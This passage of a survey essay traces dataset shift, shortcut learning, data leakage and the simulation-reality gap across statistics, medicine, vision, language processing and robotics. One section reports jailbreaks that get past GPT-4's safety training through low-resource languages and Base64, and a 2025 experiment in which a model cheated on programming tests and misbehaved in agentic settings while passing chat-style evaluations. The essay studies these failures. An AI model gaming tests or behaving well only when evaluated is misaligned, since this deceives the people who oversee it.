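Several things can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this was rarer than the three simple cases and impossible to solve. But two surveys of work on data streams, *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022), report that *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y* | *x*) often change together in practice. The surveys are more convincing on this point, since nothing restricts real-world change to one factor at a time. The system itself can also cause the change,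 as when a robot's mistakes take it into unfamiliar situations or a recommender alters its users' tastes.

### Importance weighting

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to count some cases more heavily than others. Suppose a company builds a speech recogniser from recordings of young and old speakers, with these shares and error rates:

| Speakers | Share of training data | Share in use | Error rate | Weight |
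|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50% | 5% | 0.625 |
| Old | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |

The company holds back some recordings for testing, with the same mix of speakers as the rest. On these it measures an error of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. Customers will experience 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The weight for each group is its share in use divided by its share in the training data, or in general

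*w*(*x*) = *P*_use(*x*) / *P*_train(*x*).

If the company multiplies each error on its test recordings by the speaker's weight, it gets 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 2.5% + 10% = 12.5%. This is the right figure, and the company can find it without testing the recogniser on any customers, as long as it knows who they will be.

Training can also use the same weights, so that a mistake on an old speaker counts four times as much as one on a young speaker. Whether this helps depends on the model. If a model is flexible enough to learn the true relation between *x* and *y* everywhere, then with enough data it doesn't matter where the training cases lie. But a straight line fitted to a curve can follow it closely only over a short stretch, so the best line depends on which stretch matters, and the weights determine which stretch that is.

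Four contributors to the 2009 book drew different conclusions from this. Storkey argued that a better model is the real solution and that weighting merely saves computation. Masashi Sugiyama replied that very flexible models give unstable results on limited data, so researchers have to compare simpler models and need weighted errors to compare them fairly. Arthur Gretton reported that with plenty of data and a careful choice of model, weighting had made little difference and had not always helped. Shai Ben-David thought the method's assumption that *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same was nearly empty by itself. If no input occurs in both the training and the test data, the assumption is consistent even with data in which every training answer is yes and every test answer is no. It becomes useful only with a further restriction on how answers can depend on inputs, for example that similar inputs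 usually have similar answers.

The method fails when the training data contain nobody from a group that appears in use, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. It works badly when the group is rare in those data. If one test speaker in a thousand were old, that speaker would have a weight of 500, and half of the company's estimate would depend on one person. The weights are also seldom known, so researchers often estimate them by training a second model to tell training cases from cases in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that a poor estimate can give worse results than no correction.

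Finally, weighting assumes that only the mix of speakers has changed. If old customers speak from noisier rooms than the old volunteers did, and the recogniser gets 30% of their words wrong, the true error is 17.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 12.5%.

### Selection bias in economics, covariate shift in statistics

Economists encountered the problem because they seldom choose who appears in their data. A study of wages has data only on people with jobs, and people who would have earned little may have decided not to work. This is sample selection bias, and James Heckman published solutions to it in 1974 and 1979. It can be harder to correct than covariate shift because inclusion may depend on the answer *y*, in which case reweighting by *x* is not enough.

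Heckman used two linear equations, one for the wage and one for whether a person is in the sample, and let their random errors be correlated. The economist estimates the second equation for everyone and uses it to compute a number λ for each person, which is larger for people who were unlikely to be in the sample. Somebody who has a job against the odds probably has some advantage that the data don't show, and λ measures how large that advantage is on average. Adding λ to the wage equation as a variable removes the bias if the assumptions hold. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that the method has little power when the same variables explain both wages and employment, because λ then adds almost no new information.

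Banks had the same difficulty and called their remedy "reject inference". A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, so its records contain no outcomes for the people it turned away. But it keeps their application forms and can use them to estimate how likely each kind of applicant was to be accepted.

Statisticians had also long known that the way a sample is collected changes its distribution. In a 2000 paper, Hidetoshi Shimodaira named one special case covariate shift and showed how to weight the training cases and limit the instability that weighting causes. Statisticians often prefer simple models because they want to interpret them, and a change in *P*(*x*) harms such models. In the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalls a workshop at which the eminent statistician Shun-ichi Amari asked why it was called covariate shift. Shimodaira answered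 that the term had been invented for the paper's title, and took the question as a sign that the term was not self-explanatory. By then Shimodaira had moved on to the statistics of evolutionary trees, partly for lack of a good application for covariate shift.

### Concept drift in data streams

Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger introduced concept drift in 1986, in work on programs that learn from examples one at a time. Such a program has to decide whether a surprising example is an error or the first sign of a change. Lu and colleagues summarize the original point as "what looks like noise at one time may be information at another." In 1996, Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat used concept drift as an established term and traced it to a hidden context, something that affects the answer but is missing from the data.

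Time stamps made drift visible. In a data stream, a model learns from past data and is always tested next on later data, as in Breiman's ozone project.

The remedies also differ from those in statistics. Lu and colleagues describe the Drift Detection Method, one of the most cited, which keeps a running error rate *p* and its standard deviation *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) after *n* cases. Suppose a model is at its best after 900 cases, with 10% of its answers wrong, so *s* is 0.01. If *p* + *s* later climbs to 0.12, two standard deviations above the best error rate, the method issues a warning and starts training a replacement. The replacement takes over at 0.13. The method can handle concept shift, which importance weighting cannot, but it needs the right answers soon after the predictions. A bank that waits years to see whether a loan is repaid can't use it in this form.

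### Domain adaptation in language processing

Language researchers had a different shortage, of annotated text. Programs that label the grammar of a sentence or the opinion in a review learn from text that people have annotated by hand, and annotating is slow and expensive. Large annotated collections existed for only a few kinds of text, mostly in English, while unannotated text of every kind was almost free. The researchers called each kind of text a domain, and they needed a way to use annotations from one domain in another.

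John Blitzer and colleagues proposed a widely used answer, structural correspondence learning, in 2006. It starts with pivots, which are words that behave the same way in both domains. For example, "excellent" probably signals approval in reviews of both books and kitchen knives. The program then learns from unlabelled reviews which other words tend to appear with each pivot. If "gripping" appears with "excellent" in book reviews and "sharp" appears with it in knife reviews, the program can treat "gripping" and "sharp" as counterparts without any labelled knife reviews.

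Prettenhofer and Stein (2010), in *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning*, extended the method to work across languages, where the data lack the overlap that importance weighting requires. A simple classifier trained on English reviews learns weights for English words but none for German ones. Prettenhofer and Stein used 100 to 500 pairs of translated words as pivots, along with unannotated text in both languages. Compared with machine translation of the documents, their method removed on average 59% of the extra error caused by the change of language in sentiment classification, and 30% in topic classification.

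### Dataset bias in computer vision

Computer vision researchers worked with fixed collections of photographs, each with its own test set from the same source. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a program to guess which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. On pictures from five collections, cropped to show only a car, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

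Torralba and Efros then trained detectors for cars and people on each of six collections and tested them on all six. They scored the detectors' ability to find images containing a car by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks images with cars above those without. The average score was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The detector trained on Caltech-101 had the best result on its own collection's test images, 96.9%, but averaged 26.7% on the other collections. The detector trained on PASCAL, a harder collection, scored 35.2% on PASCAL's test images and averaged 32.6% on the others.

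Such falls partly reflect the difficulty of the other test sets, and when the task was finding people, programs trained on two of the collections scored higher on other collections than on their own. The overall averages avoid this problem because each collection serves as a test equally often. Torralba and Efros suggest several causes: people choose certain kinds of image, photographers frame objects in similar ways, and annotators disagree about categories. Each collection also contains only a small sample of everything that is not a car, so a program may never have learned to reject the non-cars in other collections.

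The experiment needed no new theory or data, but Torralba and Efros found virtually no earlier papers that tested a program across collections. Researchers had known for years that the collections were unrepresentative, and had repeatedly built new ones in reaction to the faults of the old ones. But the common task framework had taught them to ask who scored highest on a collection. On the paper's web page, Torralba and Efros later listed the "few heroic efforts" at cross-collection testing that others had told them about.

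### Attempts at one vocabulary

A workshop at the 2006 NeurIPS conference brought several of these groups together and led to the 2009 book. Its editors used "dataset shift" as the general term. They included a chapter by the philosopher David Corfield, who pointed out that philosophers of science had discussed the same difficulty under the name "projectability". In 2010, Prettenhofer and Stein wrote that dataset shift and domain adaptation are the same underlying problem, and that the two terms "emerge from the viewpoints of different research communities".

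Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology in 2012, complaining that the existing terms made literature searches difficult. They found seven other names for dataset shift, including "changing environments" and "fractures between data", and contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Most authors required *P*(*y* | *x*) to stay the same, but an earlier paper co-written by Nitesh Chawla, who also co-wrote the 2012 article, required it to change. The 2012 article also defines prior probability shift inconsistently. Its formal definition holds *P*(*x* | *y*) fixed, but its conclusion holds *P*(*y* | *x*) fixed, presumably by mistake.

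Not everyone adopted the proposal. Webb and colleagues still found the terms inconsistent in 2015 and objected to parts of the new definitions. Lu and colleagues knew the 2012 scheme, in which concept shift is one type of dataset shift, but kept "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution because more and more papers on data streams used it that way. The 2012 article lists "population drift" as a name for covariate shift, but ten years later Bayram and colleagues list it as a name for a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), which is nearly the opposite.

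### Whether the separate names delayed solutions

Machine learning researchers took up Heckman's problem only in the early 2000s, more than twenty years after the economists, but they knew of his solution. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan generalized Heckman's procedure to other kinds of prediction, and the surveys by Jiang and Storkey both cite him. Jiang's survey also linked domain adaptation to covariate shift and selection bias two years after Blitzer's paper. Torralba and Efros knew of the methods for moving between domains, but did not describe the image collections as different domains because, in their view, all of them were supposed to represent one domain, the visual world.

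Much of the work did not overlap, because the fields had different data. An economist who never sees some of the answers, an engineer who sees them all a day late, and a linguist with free unannotated text need different methods. A shared name for the problem would have saved them some searching, but Heckman's correction would not have helped a data miner decide when to retrain a spam filter.

The harm is clearest in quantification, a smaller specialty that estimates what share of a group belongs to each class, such as the share of online posts that support a politician. George Forman named it in 2005 and proposed a test that creates prior probability shift by varying the share of positive cases from 0% to 100% in small steps. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) remark that until recently most papers in the specialty hardly mentioned shift of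 any kind, although they used a test that created it. They also count seven other names for prior probability shift, including "label shift" and "target shift".

As a result, researchers in quantification spent almost two decades improving methods against one type of shift and paid essentially no attention to the other two. When González and colleagues tested existing methods against all three, many that worked well under prior probability shift did badly under the others, and none worked well under all of them. A researcher who knew the list of three types would probably have asked about the other two much sooner. But Forman's test procedure may have mattered as much as the missing name, since papers could succeed by doing well on it alone.

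### Shift in the safety training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but their training examples cannot cover every language or task. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and about half of them in Zulu. An attacker who tried several rarely used languages would have succeeded with 79%. The right response to a request doesn't depend on its language, so the failure resembles covariate shift with very little overlap between training and test inputs. GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to understand the requests, but its safety training had evidently not carried over to that language.

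In the same year, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave the general problem yet another name, mismatched generalization, for cases where a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Their examples included requests in Base64, a code that represents text as strings of letters and digits. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, but safety research has remained concentrated on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing, and that even widely spoken languages received little attention.

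A change of task can have the same effect. In the November 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a model learned to cheat on programming tests and then misbehaved more widely. The researchers tried to correct it with ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in evaluations that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own with software tools. Such a model might be competently pursuing a wrong goal, or it might have learned good behaviour for only one setting. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. Training on a wider variety of situations reduced the problem, as one would expect from the older work on shift, because reweighting chat conversations cannot supply examples of a model using tools.

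## Spurious correlations and data leakage in medicine, vision, language processing and data science

A model can also fail in a new setting because it relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in its training data but does not hold elsewhere. Researchers say that such a model uses a shortcut. Psychologists and statisticians had described both the behaviour and its usual cause long before machine learning existed.

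Clever Hans was a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century and appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary signals that questioners gave as his taps reached the right number. Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner, and Hans did well only when both were true. Having the same people ask more sums would not have revealed this, because they would have given the same signals each time.

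Spurious correlations usually come from confounding, in which a third factor influences two quantities and makes them vary together. In 1899 Karl Pearson and two colleagues described an example in skulls from the Paris catacombs. Within each sex, skull length and breadth were almost unrelated. In the pooled collection they had a correlation of about 0.2, because men's skulls are on average both longer and broader. A century later, machine learning models learned spurious correlations from pooled hospital records in much the same way.

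### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

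Let *f* be the intended rule, which goes by shape, and *g* the shortcut, which goes by position. For inputs *x* from any one source,

|accuracy(*f*) − accuracy(*g*)| ≤ *P*(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)),

so the two accuracies can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which the rules disagree. If training and test pictures come from the same source, and that source never puts a star at the top left, this share is zero. A million more test pictures would not help. The tester needs pictures on which the rules disagree, and to find or make them somebody has to suspect that another rule is possible.

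### Hospital records and X-rays

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit patients at high risk to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate method was a neural network. On one set of patients it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

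*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that decided not to use a neural network to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death because it was too dangerous. A less accurate program, which expressed what it learned as readable rules, had concluded that a history of asthma lowers that risk. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using a model to send asthmatics home on the basis of this pattern would have taken away the care that produced it. Testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

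The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct the network for asthma but could not tell what else might need correcting, so they preferred logistic regression, where they could change the asthma weight by hand. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each measurement and a few terms for pairs of measurements. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and also an apparent benefit from chronic lung disease and from a history of chest pain, probably because those patients too received earlier and more aggressive care.

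Whether such a pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want the model to include the asthma effect.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a different shortcut in X-rays. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on images from a separate hospital network in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images.

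| Test images | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the pooled images than on either half because ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients raised its pooled score. A rule that used only the name of the hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, since most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify an NIH X-ray.

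To check that the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A more useful shortcut therefore improved the ordinary test result but made the model worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital also did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained.

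### Animals in unfamiliar places

Computer vision researchers had known since Torralba and Efros's 2011 comparison that programs do badly on image collections they weren't trained on, but collections differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of location, Beery, Van Horn and Perona used camera traps in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where they take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays still, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot.

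Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a program to identify animals in pictures from ten of them. It misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures taken at those same places on other days, and in 41% of pictures from nine new places, although the region and the species were the same. Cropping each picture closely around the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at the new places, so scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The places also differed in lighting, camera type and angle. In another demonstration, a commercial program identified a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence but did not report one when the cow stood on a beach.

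Earlier studies had also trained programs on camera-trap pictures, and one had reported 94.9% accuracy on animals in the Serengeti. According to Beery and colleagues, none had tested its program at a new location, although biologists who put up new cameras need a program that works there. *WildIng* (2026) pairs Beery and colleagues' pictures with images from the Serengeti to study what happens when the continent changes as well.

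### Answering without reading the question

In language processing, natural language inference is a popular test of understanding. A program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true, might be true, or must be false. For the large SNLI benchmark, paid online workers read premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

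Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It gave the right answer for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of a more varied successor, MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common answer scores about 35%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses often added "not" or "nobody" to make a sentence false. They replaced "dog" with "animal" or left out a number to make one true, and often invented a purpose to make one that might be true. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave a sample premise about two dogs in a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the one that might be true.

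Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions by whether this classifier had answered them correctly. The best model they tested that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The gap probably overstates the effect of the shortcut, since questions without obvious clues may be harder for other reasons too.

Language researchers had been finding similar clues in one dataset after another since at least 2014, including a story-completion test that programs could pass by reading only the endings. Even within this community, the problem had several names. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics", but uses "hypothesis-only bias".

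A model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis can still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. This works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The researchers wrote sentence templates for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and used them to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 test pairs. The shortcut gave the right answer for half of the pairs.

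All four models tested on HANS had done well on MultiNLI. On HANS, they were nearly perfect when the shortcut worked, but when it failed their accuracy was usually below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did equally well whichever answer was correct, so they found the test hard, but not because they relied on the shortcut.

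Training on MultiNLI did almost nothing to discourage the shortcut, because only 261 of its 392,702 training pairs contradict it. If the test set has a similar share, following the shortcut on every such pair lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models then did very well. But BERT sometimes failed on kinds of sentence missing from the added pairs. After training on many passive premises with invalid conclusions, it labeled all the valid conclusions invalid too, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut.

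Replacing the paid workers with language models does not remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could again answer without the premise when language models wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one language model's sentences worked better on those of other models than on human ones, which suggests that the models' sentences contain similar clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a way to give less weight to training examples that a program can answer from the hypothesis alone. Words such as "not" and "nobody" were still the main signs of a false sentence in SNLI, eight years after Gururangan and colleagues pointed them out. Removing the correction changed accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test by only 0.2 percentage points,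 so a researcher who looked only at that score would have had little reason to use the correction.

### One name for the shortcuts

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues brought these cases together as examples of shortcuts, which they defined as rules that work on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on systematically different data. Their examples include the cow on the beach, the X-rays and the word "not". They also count some reward hacking and some failures of simulated robots as shortcuts.

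They credit parts of the machine learning community with identifying many elements of the problem much earlier. They list several earlier names for it, including covariate shift, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, and compare it with what animal psychologists call unintended cue learning. In one of their examples, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart colours they can barely see, but were actually smelling the paint. One of the paper's co-authors heard this from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, and the footnote cites only that conversation and an email confirming it. Animal psychologists apparently also shared some of their best examples by word of mouth.

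Geirhos and colleagues borrowed a rule from psychology that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. They also recommended that tests on systematically different data become standard. Such tests would have caught most of the failures described so far, but probably not the asthma rule. If hospitals everywhere send asthmatics to intensive care, the rule will predict well at every new hospital and fail only when somebody acts on it. Zech and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with collapsed lungs, which a program might recognise by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. Such a program could work on X-rays from any hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. Finding such errors requires asking how the data arose, as statisticians who study confounding do.

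### Leakage in data science

Data scientists knew the problem mainly as leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team that included two of the same researchers won two prediction contests in 2008, partly by exploiting leaks.

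In one contest, entrants had to detect breast cancer using measurements taken from the X-rays of 1,712 patients. The winning team plotted the patients' identification numbers, which should have been meaningless, and found that they fell into separate ranges. Among the 254 patients with the lowest numbers, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% and 1.7% in the two higher ranges. The winners guessed that the organisers had combined data from different institutions, and the organisers later explained that they had added cases from other periods to obtain more patients with cancer. Mixing different groups of cases had created a spurious correlation, as it did with Pearson's skulls and with the pooled X-rays ten years later.

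In the other contest, entrants had to identify hospital patients with pneumonia. The organisers had deleted the diagnosis from the records, so patients whose only recorded illness was pneumonia were left with no recorded illness. Rosset and colleagues estimated that this clue alone gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly better than the runner-up's entry. Their own entry reached 0.88, and so did a version in which they left out the clue and let a program construct variables from the records. Someone could therefore have benefited from the leak without knowing about it, and Rosset and colleagues thought this was the greater danger in commercial work.

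Their main advice was to use only information recorded before the moment of prediction. They had learned how hard this is at IBM, where a model was meant to predict which companies would buy IBM products. When the team added text from the companies' websites, a product's name predicted its purchase because companies mentioned the product after they had bought it.

Scientists in other fields made the same mistakes when they adopted machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews from 17 fields, including radiology, genomics and software engineering, that together had found errors in 329 papers. All 20 reviews reported leakage. In computer security, reviewers found problems in all 30 papers they examined. The 2023 journal version counts 294 papers.

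Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using the test set to choose variables, and leaving duplicates in both sets. The fifth is using a variable that gives away the answer, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from the fact that a patient takes drugs for it. In the other three, the test data don't match the situation the scientist wants to study, because they are older than the training data, come from the same patients, or are a biased sample. Kapoor and Narayanan put Zech's X-ray study in this last group, so the same study is an example of a shortcut in one literature and of leakage in another.

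Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several political scientists had reported that complex models far outperform logistic regression. Of the 12 papers they found with complete code and data, four contained errors, and these were the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading journals. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. Another used variables that were close substitutes for civil war. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three cases and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. The errors were visible only in the code and data, not in the text of the papers.

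Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that "each research community has independently rediscovered these pitfalls". This is the most direct support so far for the idea that boundaries hide failures. They add that fields use different terms for the same errors, which made a systematic search difficult. But they did not measure who had cited whom, and they offer another reason the older advice did not help. That advice was written for contests, where the organisers keep the test answers secret, and for companies, which can try a model on a few customers before relying on it. A scientist usually has all the data from the beginning and no later trial, so the advice covers only part of the problem.

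### Whether experts in the subject made the difference

Noticing these failures did not always require expertise in the subject. In Caruana's account of the asthma case, the modellers noticed the rule themselves, although the story is often told as if the doctors did. Caruana remarks that "you don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." The modellers asked the doctors about it at the next meeting, and the doctors worked out why it was true in the data. The doctors did not raise the similar problem with chest pain, which nobody saw until a later model displayed it.

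The contest winners needed no medical knowledge to plot identification numbers, though only the organisers could confirm where the numbers came from. Claudia Perlich, one of the winners, won several contests and then organised two, according to mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), a blogger's notes on a guest lecture. Gururangan and colleagues used an off-the-shelf classifier and gave it only half of the input. In the civil war research, two computer scientists found errors that political scientists and their reviewers had missed.

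Expertise mattered more in the other cases. Building HANS required knowing which changes of word order alter a sentence's meaning, and McCoy and colleagues took several of its constructions from psychologists' studies of how people misread. Several of Zech's co-authors worked in hospital departments, but even they had to look through the images to notice that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner, which stored its images with black and white reversed. Biologists supplied Beery's photographs and identified the species, while vision researchers contributed the idea of testing at new places.

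In most of these cases, researchers found the problem through an unusual check, such as reading the model, hiding part of the input, changing the source of the data or rerunning the code. Experts were most useful afterwards, in explaining the pattern and judging whether it was legitimate. Any of the communities could have run these checks earlier, but their members had little reason to, because doing so would not have raised the usual test score. This evidence is biased, however, because a doctor or linguist who removed a misleading variable before training would have prevented a failure and had nothing to publish.

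### Reward models and leaked test questions

Developers of language models now face both problems. Many train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its score as the reward for training the language model. If people in the training data tended to choose the longer answer, the reward model can use length as a shortcut. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training in their experiments.

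In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues compared pairs of answers in which one exaggerated a single feature, such as length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Models trained on human preferences chose the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with people in about 40%. The researchers then added training examples in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one, much as McCoy and colleagues had done with sentence pairs. This reduced the disagreement, but most of it remained.

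Leakage returned because language models learn from text collected across the internet, which includes many published test questions. Language researchers call this contamination, and Kapoor and Narayanan list it under duplicates. Language researchers were aware of the problem by 2020, when OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that it had searched the training text for test questions but that a bug had left some of them in.

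Finding the duplicates is harder for outsiders, who rarely have access to the training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues therefore used a test much like the one without premises on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software. They gave models the description of a fault but not the program, and asked which file contained the fault. Models named the right file for up to 76% of faults in the benchmark, but at most 53% of faults in software outside it, which suggests that they partly remembered the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the most widely used version of the benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory.

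## The gap between simulation and reality in robotics and in tests of language models

Training a robot in a simulator and then running it in a real room is an extreme case of distribution shift. Roboticists could hardly overlook it, because they are trying to produce a working machine and eventually have to run the policy on one. If the simulated floor had more grip than the real one, the trainer sees the robot fall when it tries to walk. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap or the sim-to-real gap, and they were warning each other about it by 1991. Researchers who test language models with simulated customers and offices took up the idea much later. They also have a problem that roboticists don't, because a language model can sometimes tell that its surroundings are simulated.

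### Early warnings and simulator exploits

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an early warning in *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for a Paris conference in December 1991. Some researchers wanted to evolve control programs for robots, and simulation appealed to them because testing every candidate on a physical robot takes so long. Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they measure, and often return something else entirely.

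In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) of the University of Sussex complained that many so-called simulations were models of imaginary robots. They warned that such models could lead people to study problems that don't exist in the real world and to ignore problems that do.

Evolution and reinforcement learning make a simulator's errors more serious, because both favour whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of an error. After the trouble with the falling walkers, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, some of them reached impossible speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. Sims's simulator used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. A weight bouncing on a spring shows what can go wrong. Its energy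 should stay the same, but the Euler method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (2π*fh*)²,

where *f* is the number of bounces per second and *h* is the length of a step in seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that bounces ten times a second gains about 39%. Fast movements can therefore produce energy from nothing, and the twitching swimmers exploited an error of this sort until Sims corrected the simulator.

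In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard the drums brake. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These solutions braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which earned the solutions a perfect score.

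Sims wanted fast swimming and Feldt wanted gentle braking, and in a correct simulator the scores would have measured both, so neither researcher had chosen a bad objective. Feldt became suspicious only because the results were too good for such a hard problem. He later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software, and Lehman and colleagues report that this work came to be seen as an important early contribution to a branch of software engineering.

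### Sources of the gap and remedies

In a recent survey, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The first is a difference between two worlds. Its main component is

*G*_dyn = E[*D*(*T*_sim(· | *s*, *a*), *T*_real(· | *s*, *a*))],

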